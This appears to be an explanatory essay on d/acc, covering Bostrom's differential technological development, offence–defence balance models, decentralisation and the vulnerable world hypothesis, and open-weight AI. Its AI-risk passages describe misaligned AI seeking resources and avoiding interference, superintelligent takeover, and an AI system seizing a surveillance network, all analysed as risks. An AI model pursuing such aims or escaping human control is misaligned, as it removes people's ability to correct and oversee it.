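# The case for defensive and decentralised technology, and how it depends on AI risk

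## What defensive and decentralised technology development proposes

Defensive and decentralised technology development is a proposal to build protections such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software before inventions that make attack easier. Its supporters also want these protections to work without a powerful authority in charge of them. The best-known version is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin put forward in November 2023. Buterin created the Ethereum blockchain and, as Fortune (2023) noted, has since gained influence well beyond the cryptocurrency world. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

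Much of the interest in d/acc comes from people who worry about advanced AI. Buterin shares their worries but thinks the proposal would be sound even if they proved mostly unfounded. Knowing what he took from an older idea and what he added to it helps in judging that claim.

### An older idea about the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of ways humanity could die out or permanently ruin its future. Bostrom argued that if a technology promises large profits, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single release could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps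 in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it means deploying defences before many independent powers have the means of attack, because a technology that many share is very hard to contain.

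Some of the technologies Bostrom wanted to speed up fit poorly with d/acc. They included surveillance, because it makes regulation easier to enforce, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Bostrom granted that superintelligence is dangerous, but thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and that having it early would reduce other risks. So the principle alone does not settle whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

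McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, compared the benefits and risks of delaying superintelligence. A year of delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also leaves humanity exposed for another year to other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent. McAleese guessed that a year of safety research cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by about one percentage point. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers add only roughly 0.0001 points a year, so delay would increase total risk only if other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, added more than about a point a year. The one-point figure rests on two guesses, that the risk would have been 50% had superintelligence arrived in 2022 and that it would fall to almost nothing over fifty years, but the same comparison can be made with other estimates.

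*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's twenty-year-old idea into advice for governments, research charities and companies. It recommends advancing defensive technologies, which reduce the harm another technology does; safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous; and substitutes, which deliver the same benefit with less risk. Its model case is low-emission energy, a substitute that societies have deliberately favoured. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues make the modest claim that both are "sometimes viable". They also weakened their proposal in revision, from a "responsible innovation principle" to a "consideration", a lens that cannot replace broader governance.

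In a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, one of the co-authors, finds a much earlier precedent in the Mohists of ancient China. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught cities under attack how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. They wanted a peaceful and rather authoritarian social order. Buterin added the commitment to spreading power, which does not follow from favouring defence alone.

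### The quarrel of 2023

Buterin was joining a debate that was already prominent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking developers to stop for six months training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The request was fairly narrow. It did not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market, as the institute wrote in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

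On the other side stood effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible. A pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos, introduced it in a May 2022 tweet, which The New Atlantis quotes in *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the reasoning, starting from physics. It argues that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, that life, intelligence and capitalism are all forms of this tendency, and that people should help it along. It also argues that regulators cannot steer the process well, because they work with crude models of a chaotic system, and that they make civilisation less able to adapt by suppressing variety. Beff Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life, so the replacement of humans by machines would not trouble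 them as it troubles Buterin.

The complaint about regulators could be right even if the argument from physics is wrong. The argument from physics is weaker, because the universe favouring something doesn't give people a reason to want it. A reader illustrated this in a comment beneath the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who leaves a cancer untreated because the patient's body will nourish the ecosystem.

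In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made a more commercial version of the case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, that markets direct it better than any planner could, and that together they form a "techno-capital machine" that keeps raising living standards. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it generates, while the rest goes to society. He also argues that if AI can find cures and prevent car crashes, slowing it causes preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". The reviewer at 404 Media thought he was fighting a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract and disagree about particular technologies.

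Buterin took up that dispute six weeks later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He accepts much of Andreessen's argument, saying that the rise in life expectancy over the past century dwarfs the temporary falls during the two world wars, and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. But he thinks that direction matters as well as speed, and that the profit motive alone is not enough to set the right direction. As evidence, he cites the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels, which improved because decades of concern about the climate drew engineers and public money to them.

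Buterin sees AI as a special case because it is a new type of mind that might displace humans as the dominant species. He fears that a superintelligent AI could wipe people out or keep them as something like pets, and that AI could let a few humans rule all the others. He argues that if OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, similar tools might let a political elite of 500 control a country. A strong world body in charge of AI might make extinction less likely but permanent tyranny more likely. In nine social media polls, Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI monopolised by a single body or delayed by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. The samples were small and drawn from his own audience, so the wider public may feel differently.

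### What d/acc asks for

d/acc tells people to build technologies that shift the offence–defence balance (roughly, what an attack costs compared with what it costs to prevent) towards defence, and to do so without handing more power to central authorities. Buterin thinks the two aims support each other. Switzerland can afford to leave so much to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The open steppes of Eurasia, in his telling, produced the reverse.

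He sorts defence into four areas, two of which concern the physical world. At large scale, he cares less about missile shields than about infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war with Russia. At the biological scale, he wants to make it hard for airborne diseases to spread. He also imagines open-source vaccines, made locally and taken as a nasal spray, reaching people within a month of an outbreak.

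The other two areas concern information, and Buterin separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers attacks where agreement is easy, such as a thief breaking into a digital wallet. One of its tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that can let someone prove they are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen they are. The other area covers cases where agreement is harder, such as misleading posts. Buterin's example of a defence against these is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that favours corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

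Buterin acknowledges that the four areas leave out superintelligence. To address it, he separately suggests building AI as a tool for people rather than an independent agent, then connecting it ever more closely to the human brain. In his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he concedes that this suggestion had felt disconnected from the four areas, but argues that both draw on many of the same technologies.

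By then the idea had a following. Buterin had given a long interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which had also pointed listeners to a start-up programme called def/acc. In November 2024 the Ethereum conference Devcon held a one-day summit on d/acc. Buterin presented the idea there in *The d/acc Vision* (2024), to an audience that included cryptographers and people working on pandemics.

The follow-up explains the name by considering what would happen without each part. Without "defensive", Buterin argues, the result is a decentralised e/acc. It may stop one faction from becoming a global dictator, but wherever attack is easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe or of a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. It also has no good answer if humans as a whole lose power to AI systems. Without "decentralised", safety depends on a central authority that may itself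 be the source of the danger. Buterin's example is Covid. He says government-funded research may have started the pandemic, which is not an established fact, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. Without "acceleration", people give up the benefits of growth, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead. Buterin accepts that nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but he does not think such restraint can last forever.

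### Terms from the debate about AI risk

In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. One route to it is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for instance to make a pathogen more contagious. Another is misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and could cause harm without any malicious human involved. Buterin fears such a system because almost any goal becomes easier to reach with more resources and less interference, and humans both occupy the resources and might interfere. A takeover would occur if AI systems gained control over humanity against its will. Air filters and better passwords have an obvious use against misuse, but it is much less clear how they would help against a takeover.

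Timelines, or estimates of how soon a given level of AI will arrive, vary greatly. McAleese cites two expert surveys from the 2010s, one estimating a 50% chance of broadly human-level AI by 2040 and the other by about 2066. The critics Buterin found most persuasive had a far shorter timeline in mind, with three years to human-level AI and three more to superintelligence, which would leave too little time for defences to mature. In response, he considered legal liability and, as a stronger measure, a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

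An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. Publishing them spreads power, as d/acc recommends, but nobody can then recall the model if it turns out to help attackers.

### The argument as premises

Buterin does not present d/acc as a formal argument, but his case rests on five claims:

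1. Technology is on balance very good for people, and delaying it across the board costs a great deal.
2. Some technologies are dangerous all the same, a few of them catastrophically so.
3. People can steer technology by choosing what to build and fund first.
4. By steering it, they can make defence cheaper than attack in the areas that matter.
5. They can do this without central control.

If all five premises hold, people should accelerate technology selectively, favouring technologies that protect them and spread power. The premises do not establish whether the benefits of this protection outweigh its drawbacks.

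None of the five premises mentions AI. AI is Buterin's gravest example of a dangerous technology, but the second premise would hold even if AI turned out to be safe, because engineered viruses would still be dangerous. He can support the other premises with evidence from life expectancy, the ozone layer, vaccines and cryptography. So there is some support for his claim that d/acc does not depend on AI risk.

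The premise about steering technology doesn't mention AI, but it still depends on AI. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) admires the essay and reads it as a serious attempt at differential technology development. But he points out that Buterin rejects profit as a guide without specifying what changes to markets would do better. Safety is often a public good that markets undersupply, and Nielsen mentions a carbon price as the sort of remedy to look for. He is also more hopeful than Buterin about restraint, since people have given up or restricted asbestos, CFCs and DDT. Those changes took years, which short AI timelines might not allow.

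Cheap defence is more plausible against a criminal with a virus than against an AI system that can outthink the defenders. Doing without central control looks reasonable if the worst an open-weight model can do is help with fraud, but reckless if it can help any user kill millions. If AI were harmless, the case for defence would also be weaker, because it would have to rest on natural pandemics and ordinary crime, and Andreessen's complaint that delay does harm would be stronger. Which premises still hold if AI is far less dangerous than Buterin thinks, and which hold if it is far more dangerous?

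## What makes a technology defensive

d/acc depends on the claim that people can make defence cheaper than attack. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about what that comparison means, and their work shows that a technology can protect people in one way while endangering them in another.

### The offence–defence balance

The idea comes from the study of war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which a state arms itself to feel safer and its neighbours, feeling less safe, arm in turn, even if nobody wanted to attack. Jervis thought the dilemma was mildest when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defence had the advantage. A state can then make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe. If attack has the advantage, even a peaceful state has a reason to strike first.

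One way to measure the offence–defence balance is by cost. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on its defences, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that this treats the ratio as fixed, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. Half a border wall does little good, because attackers can go around it, so doubling the budget to finish the wall much more than doubles its value. They think France might have fared better in 1940 if both it and Germany had spent twice as much, since France could then have extended the Maginot Line, its chain of fortifications, along the Belgian border.

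A function F(A, D), rather than a fixed ratio, can describe the balance between attack and defence. It gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. Two measures of the balance follow from it. The first is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a given level of success. The second is the attacker's expected success when the ratio of the two investments is held constant. A higher value on either measure means that attack is easier, and both can change as D grows. They also depend on who is fighting, by what means and over what, so there is no single balance between attack and defence in general.

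### A worked case: ten flaws in a program

Suppose a program contains ten unknown security flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them at random, and each finds one flaw per unit of effort on average. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. If the attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, with neither spending more than ten, the attacker finds A flaws on average, and each has a (10 − D)/10 chance of having escaped the defender. The expected number of usable flaws is therefore A × (10 − D)/10.

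| Defender's effort | Usable flaws if the attacker spends the same | Effort the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

When attacker and defender each search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Beyond five units of effort, the attacker increasingly finds flaws that the defender has already repaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasion, where attackers can mass troops at a weak point until the defenders have enough to hold the whole front.

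The model leaves out some things that matter in practice. Developers add new flaws as they write new code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than developers create them. On the other hand, if both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations with outdated security, points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is little comfort if companies don't invest in defence.

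Defenders have to repair flaws as well as find them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the two as separate investments. In its model, attacking stops being worthwhile once the rate of discovery multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold. A company that finds flaws twice as fast but takes twice as long to repair them is therefore no closer to deterring attackers.

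A half-finished defensive programme can be worse than none, which is awkward for d/acc. If a new tool raises the effort of both attacker and defender from one unit to five, the attacker ends up with nearly three times as many usable flaws.

### Four meanings of "defensive"

People call a technology defensive for at least four reasons. Its makers may intend it to keep people safe. It may actually reduce harm. It may be hard to use for attack, so that someone with bad intentions gains little from it. Or it may lower everyone's incentive to attack, including its owner's.

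An air filter in a school has all four properties. Buterin's own test in *d/acc* is mainly whether a tool is hard to use for attack. He wants tools that work better for building and protecting than for destroying, so that safety does not depend on good people or good AI systems being in charge.

Purpose is the least informative of the four. Nielsen notes that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive. More recently, in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), written at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet set out to protect the United States from threats that AI makes possible. Since nobody can predict what 100,000 AI agents might invent, they argue, the country must run a large effort of its own to find out. They also fear that an adversary could use AI to disable existing deterrents, so they recommend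 preparing many different means of attack. Although their aim is protective, the programme would produce a stock of new ways to attack, and they admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

### Hard cases

Missile defence is meant to protect people and can save many lives, but it does not get better as both sides build more missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires its own missiles at incoming ones. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with an 80% chance of hitting. If ten missiles arrive, two get through on average; if a hundred arrive, twenty do. The ship could avoid this only by firing so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. If the missiles are nuclear, even two getting through is too many. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recounts that the United States invested heavily in the Strategic Defense Initiative,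 a Cold War plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, but never achieved an impenetrable shield.

The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a critique of what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", warns that anti-missile systems can be highly destabilising. A country with a working shield has less to fear from striking first because it can block retaliation, and its rival may attack before the shield is ready.

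A shift towards defence may not reduce the harm that war does. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they can keep the peace with few arms. When attack has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. The states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war they fight is large. A partial move away from extreme offensive advantage could therefore make them worse off. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) takes the view that it matters little which side is ahead, because the goal is to push towards defence either way. The model is a problem for this view, because whether a small push helps may depend on the starting point.

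Vaccines show why a product should be judged separately from the research behind it. A finished vaccine protects people and is hard to use as a weapon. Nielsen points out that someone could kill people by withholding one, but nobody would call the vaccine offensive for that reason. Some research intended to prepare for pandemics is far more dangerous. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists may make a pathogen more contagious or deadlier to learn which threats to expect. An accident could cause the outbreak they hoped to prevent, and a published method could help someone cause one deliberately. Methods for quickly producing vaccines against whatever pathogen appears offer much of the same protection without creating a new threat.

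The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that automated tools for detecting software flaws may also help criminals exploit them, but Buterin expects such tools to favour defence in the end. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that if attackers alone had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would find many holes, but if everyone had one, developers could run it before release and leave attackers almost nothing to find. He expects some bugs to survive, either because people struggle to specify what they want a program to do or because they don't care much about its security. He does not think these exceptions apply to systems that keep people alive, and he acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts.

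*Superintelligence Strategy* argues the opposite, on the grounds that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw while defenders have to patch them all. The ten-flaw model shows how both views could be right. A defender who has found nine of the ten flaws is still exposed to an attacker willing to search everywhere, but that danger disappears once the defender finds the last one. The disagreement is about whether defenders of real software can find every flaw.

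Some computer defences are of little use to attackers. A delay on bank transfers, for example, is much harder to misuse than a tool that finds software bugs. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) compares how fast defenders detect an intrusion with how fast attackers get past each layer of protection. In its model, a small improvement in the defenders' relative speed can offset an exponentially larger number of attacks. Defenders can get this improvement by slowing attackers down, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by limiting how quickly money can leave an account. Attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

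Whether surveillance is defensive depends largely on what it reveals about individuals. Buterin wants public health workers to test sewage for unusual pathogens, and volunteers to look for clusters of people reporting illness on social media. He argues that if these tools were open to everyone, a government could not hide an outbreak in its own country. A sewage sample mixes the waste of many households, so it can show that a virus is present without showing who has it. Facial recognition can also be described as a public safety measure, but it identifies individuals, so a government can use it to find its opponents. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities let a protest go ahead, use camera footage to identify the people who took part, and come for them days or months later.

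Ukraine's drones show why it is hard to judge a technology by its effect in one war. Ukraine has destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet very cheaply, despite having no real navy. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin considers the hopeful possibility that such weapons could make every island impossible to attack. But he warns that military technology easily has consequences its makers did not intend. Someone might start building weapons because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that the world's attention has moved to a very different war in Gaza. He doubts that anyone can pick a country and count on it remaining both good and dominant.

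He says most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains rather than blasts or radiation. He therefore prefers resilient infrastructure, which would include village solar power and local food production.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growing drone swarms to favour attackers at first. They think defenders could later gain the upper hand if they can fill the airspace around a target, which is more plausible with drones than with missiles because a drone can hover and take on several attackers in turn. A drone builder in 2026 could still learn very little from this about who will benefit first.

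### Objections to sorting technologies this way

The cases above all involve dual use, meaning that the same technology can both protect and harm. Nielsen thinks this is true of most technologies and finds it easier to ask whose interests a technology serves. Buterin accepts that any classification will be imperfect, but his proposal requires only that some technologies be clearly safer to speed up than others, and air filters are clearly safer than weapons. Dual use is a bigger problem for new technologies that fall between these extremes, because people have to guess how attackers and defenders will use them.

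Guesses about whether a technology favours attack or defence have a poor record. Before the First World War, European leaders planned for rapid attack because they believed new technology favoured it. Machine guns and barbed wire, which they already had, favoured defence, and the result was years of attrition. The fortifications of the Mohists in ancient China did reduce the toll of invasions, until attackers developed better siege techniques.

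The balance between offence and defence is difficult to measure, even with hindsight. Because death rates from conflict show no clear long-term trend, some writers infer that the balance rarely changes. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The First World War supports this, since millions died while defence had the advantage.

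A related worry is that safety work can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Buterin favours research on making AI systems behave well, except when it ends up improving their capabilities. A system that follows instructions more reliably is safer to use, but it is also a better product and more useful to an attacker. Buterin also points to criticism of evaluations, which measure what a model can do. People can use a good test of a dangerous ability to tell when to worry, but developers can also use it to learn how to improve that ability.

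### When strength in one area makes up for weakness in another

Critics also argue that defending most areas is useless if one remains open. Buterin replies that strong defence in some areas can compensate for weak defence in others. Cannons made castles obsolete, he says, but it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago. A reader commenting beneath *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* counters that secure computers do not stop a virus, and that physical warfare heavily favours attack once nuclear weapons are included.

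Buterin's reply holds for attacks that have to pass through several areas. If a terrorist group needs to steal a pathogen's design from a laboratory's computers, better software security can prevent a biological attack. But the reply fails if the group can choose its route and needs to succeed only once, because defending most areas still leaves the attackers a way through.

In the most extreme version of this problem, Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be trivially easy to make and could threaten civilisation, but that people don't yet know enough to discover. If none exist, he finds d/acc very sensible. If some do, as in what Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, he considers d/acc only a good start, because the only protection would be not to learn the recipe.

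The Course Correct goes further and argues that defence in one area can create weakness in another. It imagines a country that builds impenetrable walls because it fears invasion by a neighbour. A second neighbour has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon but has never used it, because the disease would spread back across the border. The walls would contain the disease, so the second neighbour can now attack without infecting itself. In the essay's invented figures, where a higher ratio favours defence, the walls improve the balance with the first neighbour from 1:2 to 3:1 but worsen the balance with the second to 1:50. The average is about 1:4, which makes the country less safe than it was before it built the walls.

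The story shows that such a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. The walls would have to stop nearly all movement of people, and the essay suggests that an alliance with the second neighbour might solve the problem. In a more realistic version, a state develops a vaccine, keeps it for its own population and then has less to fear from its own biological weapon. Sharing the vaccine widely would remove most of that danger.

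### Armouring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Buterin wrote his 2025 essay in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, kills almost everyone. He argues that defence should do more to make people and their systems hard for any attacker to harm, with measures such as clean air and secure software, and less to find and stop dangerous people or AI systems before they act. He describes this as doing more to armour the sheep and less to hunt down all the wolves.

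He objects to relying on catching threats in advance, partly for political reasons. Catching every threat would require a single dominant power to watch the whole world, and rival states would feel threatened by its surveillance. He also fears that a powerful AI system could take over the surveillance network and use it to attack, which it could not do with an air filter.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agrees that armour is better when people have the choice, but thinks they often don't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone enough body armour to prevent it. He would decide case by case. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to ensure that the most powerful AI systems at any time have good aims, even if some weaker ones do not. Buterin asks only for a larger share of defence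 to come from armour, so the two men disagree less about most threats than their metaphors suggest.

Defences that are technically feasible may still not be built. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that even after Covid, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, let alone invest massively in defences against the next pandemic. Buterin made a similar complaint on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that many useful protections against disease would need no coercion and at most $5 billion of public money, yet nobody was putting them in place.

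The comparison with murder is also less useful for catastrophes. Police usually catch murderers after the killing, and society can survive the murders it fails to prevent. If someone releases an engineered virus that kills millions, arresting them afterwards does very little good. The police would have to find that person beforehand, which would require much closer surveillance of ordinary people than murder investigations do.

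## What decentralisation adds, and when it conflicts with defence

A government that could find every would-be mass killer in advance could use the same methods to find its critics. This is why Buterin wants defences that work without a powerful authority. But people use "decentralised" for several different arrangements, and one of them can make attacks easier.

### Many owners, many places, many people deciding

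A technology can be decentralised in who owns it, where it runs, or who makes decisions about it, and one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Starlink runs on thousands of satellites, but a single company owns them and can cut off a region. Community Notes also belongs to a single company, yet a correction appears only when users who usually disagree with each other have approved it. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it at home, although its developer alone decided how to train it.

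A system that runs in many places can better survive an attack, since one missile can destroy a power station but not ten thousand village solar panels. Having many owners makes it hard for any one of them to cut off the others. Sharing decisions makes abuse harder, because a would-be tyrant has to win other people over first.

Decentralisation conflicts with defence mainly because it creates many owners. If any owner can cause a catastrophe alone, each extra owner adds to the danger. The danger falls with each extra person who must agree before anyone can act, which is why militaries require two officers to launch a nuclear missile.

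Suppose, for illustration, that each owner of a dangerous technology has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying to cause a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n owners tries in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. A defence that stops 99% of attempts reduces each owner's chance of success to one in a hundred million a year.

| Owners | Yearly chance of catastrophe, no defence | Yearly chance if defence stops 99% of attempts |
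|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |

Suppose the alternative is a central authority that keeps the technology to itself and has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Without the defence, spreading the technology is safer only if fewer than about 10,000 people own it. With the defence, that limit rises to about a million people. If two independent authorities had to agree before using the technology, each with a 1% chance of wanting to abuse it, the risk from central control would fall to 0.01%.

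Attackers copy one another, and two governments may share the same bad motive, so the real risks would not be independent. Even so, the safe number of owners depends on how many of them would attack, how well defences work, and how much people can trust the authority.

### Why a protector can be dangerous

Buterin fears a strongman who offers protection where attack is easy. To provide that protection, the strongman must watch many people and keep enough force to overpower any of them. Whoever runs the government next inherits those powers. Where defence is easy, people can look after more of their own safety and have less reason to hand such powers over.

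The argument works best for defences that individuals and small communities own. An encrypted phone protects its owner from the state as well as from thieves. A missile shield does not protect citizens from their own government, and impregnable borders give that government no reason to treat them better. Mountains protected the Swiss cantons, but they can also keep a liberating army away from a local tyrant.

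Concentrated control of AI could also do harm without producing a tyrant. Whole countries might depend on a few foreign companies, and Buterin complains that the leading laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries' people and include nothing enforceable for everyone else. He also expects companies protecting a lead to become more secretive and trust fewer outsiders, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). A Chinese commentary, 钛媒体's *To Anthropic*, compares the American AI company Anthropic to a water supplier that refuses to reveal its pipes or accept inspection because somebody might poison the water. Customers face a different risk if the supplier alone sets the safety standard and decides who gets access.

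In 2023, Buterin ran nine informal polls, described in *My techno-optimism*, asking his followers on three platforms whether they would prefer a ten-year delay to a monopoly held by a company, a government or an international body. They consistently preferred the delay, which suggests that they share his distrust of monopoly. The size of the majorities surprised him, and he thought it might mean that people now underrate the harm a decade of delay would do.

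Delay won regardless of who the monopolist was, so respondents probably disliked monopoly itself rather than companies or governments in particular. The polls show little beyond that, because the same people may have voted on several platforms and nobody could choose a monopoly under outside supervision. The question also assumed that a ten-year delay would hold. A worldwide delay needs inspectors and penalties, so people who voted against a monopolist might have ended up with a powerful enforcer anyway.

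### The vulnerable world hypothesis

d/acc builds on Bostrom's idea about the order of inventions, but Bostrom also made the most serious case against relying on decentralisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, but it cannot uninvent a technology.

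Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. Building a real nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could ban glass, metal and batteries, and a single angry person could destroy a city.

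The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop crimes that small groups plan in secret, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary so much that at least a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

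Bostrom argues that if small groups had such a weapon, states would need preventive policing good enough to stop almost every attempt, and global governance would have to ensure that no country opted out. He imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones around their necks, with software that analyses the recordings and alerts human officers. He presents this as a thought experiment and acknowledges that such surveillance could make tyranny easier. He doesn't assert that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that it is false.

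The case for policing needs four premises, the first of which is that a black ball exists. Past inventions are weak evidence either way, because new research explores possibilities that older research could not reach. Engineered viruses are the nearest known candidate, though making one still takes skill and equipment. Even a small chance per invention adds up over centuries.

It also depends on somebody being willing to use the technology, and a few people would be. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to kill far more people than it did. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the median number of deaths in the non-state bioterrorism events listed on Wikipedia is zero. This is reassuring about the present, but it mainly shows that attacks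 are difficult, and in Bostrom's example they are easy.

The third premise, that only close policing would be enough, is the weakest. Every milder measure would fail against the imaginary bomb because its ingredients are everywhere and no shield can stop it. A real discovery might need a rare material that governments could control, or there might be a cheap defence. For example, an engineered respiratory virus still has to travel through the air, where a filter can catch it.

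Finally, policing has to work and do less harm than it prevents. To work, it would have to be nearly perfect in every country for as long as the danger lasted. It could also do great harm if a tyrant took control of it. If the chance of that were 1% each year, it would be 63% over a century. Bostrom's supporters can reply that people have recovered from tyrannies but cannot recover from extinction. That reply is weaker if Buterin is right that AI could make a tyranny permanent.

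Bostrom's argument therefore holds against decentralisation where attacks take few resources, defence is impossible and the ingredients are too common to control. d/acc offers no solution in that case, as Nielsen's worry about "recipes for ruin" already suggested. Engineers and governments must make decisions about technologies without knowing whether those technologies meet these conditions, and in 2026 the most disputed of these was the open-weight AI model.

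### Open-weight models

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published an open letter to American policymakers in support of open-weight AI. The Chinese commentator 肚腩 (2026) explained in *35家公司联名* that they asked the government not to use disputes about security and intellectual property as grounds for broad restrictions. The list of signatories grew from 25 companies and organisations to well over a hundred, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Some had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people need to run such models. At the time, policymakers in Washington were worried about how strong China's open models had become.

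Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, was the most notable absence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. The company said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander found this ambiguous because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A policy that permits only harmless models might permit very few by then.

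Alexander is neutral on open-weight models, and his reasons are unusual for someone so worried about superintelligence. He accepts that they are the only models users can truly own, and he fears that without them people may enter the AI age as "corporate serfs" instead of "free yeomen". He also accepts that training a model to refuse harmful requests gives no lasting protection once its weights are public, because anyone can download and retrain it.

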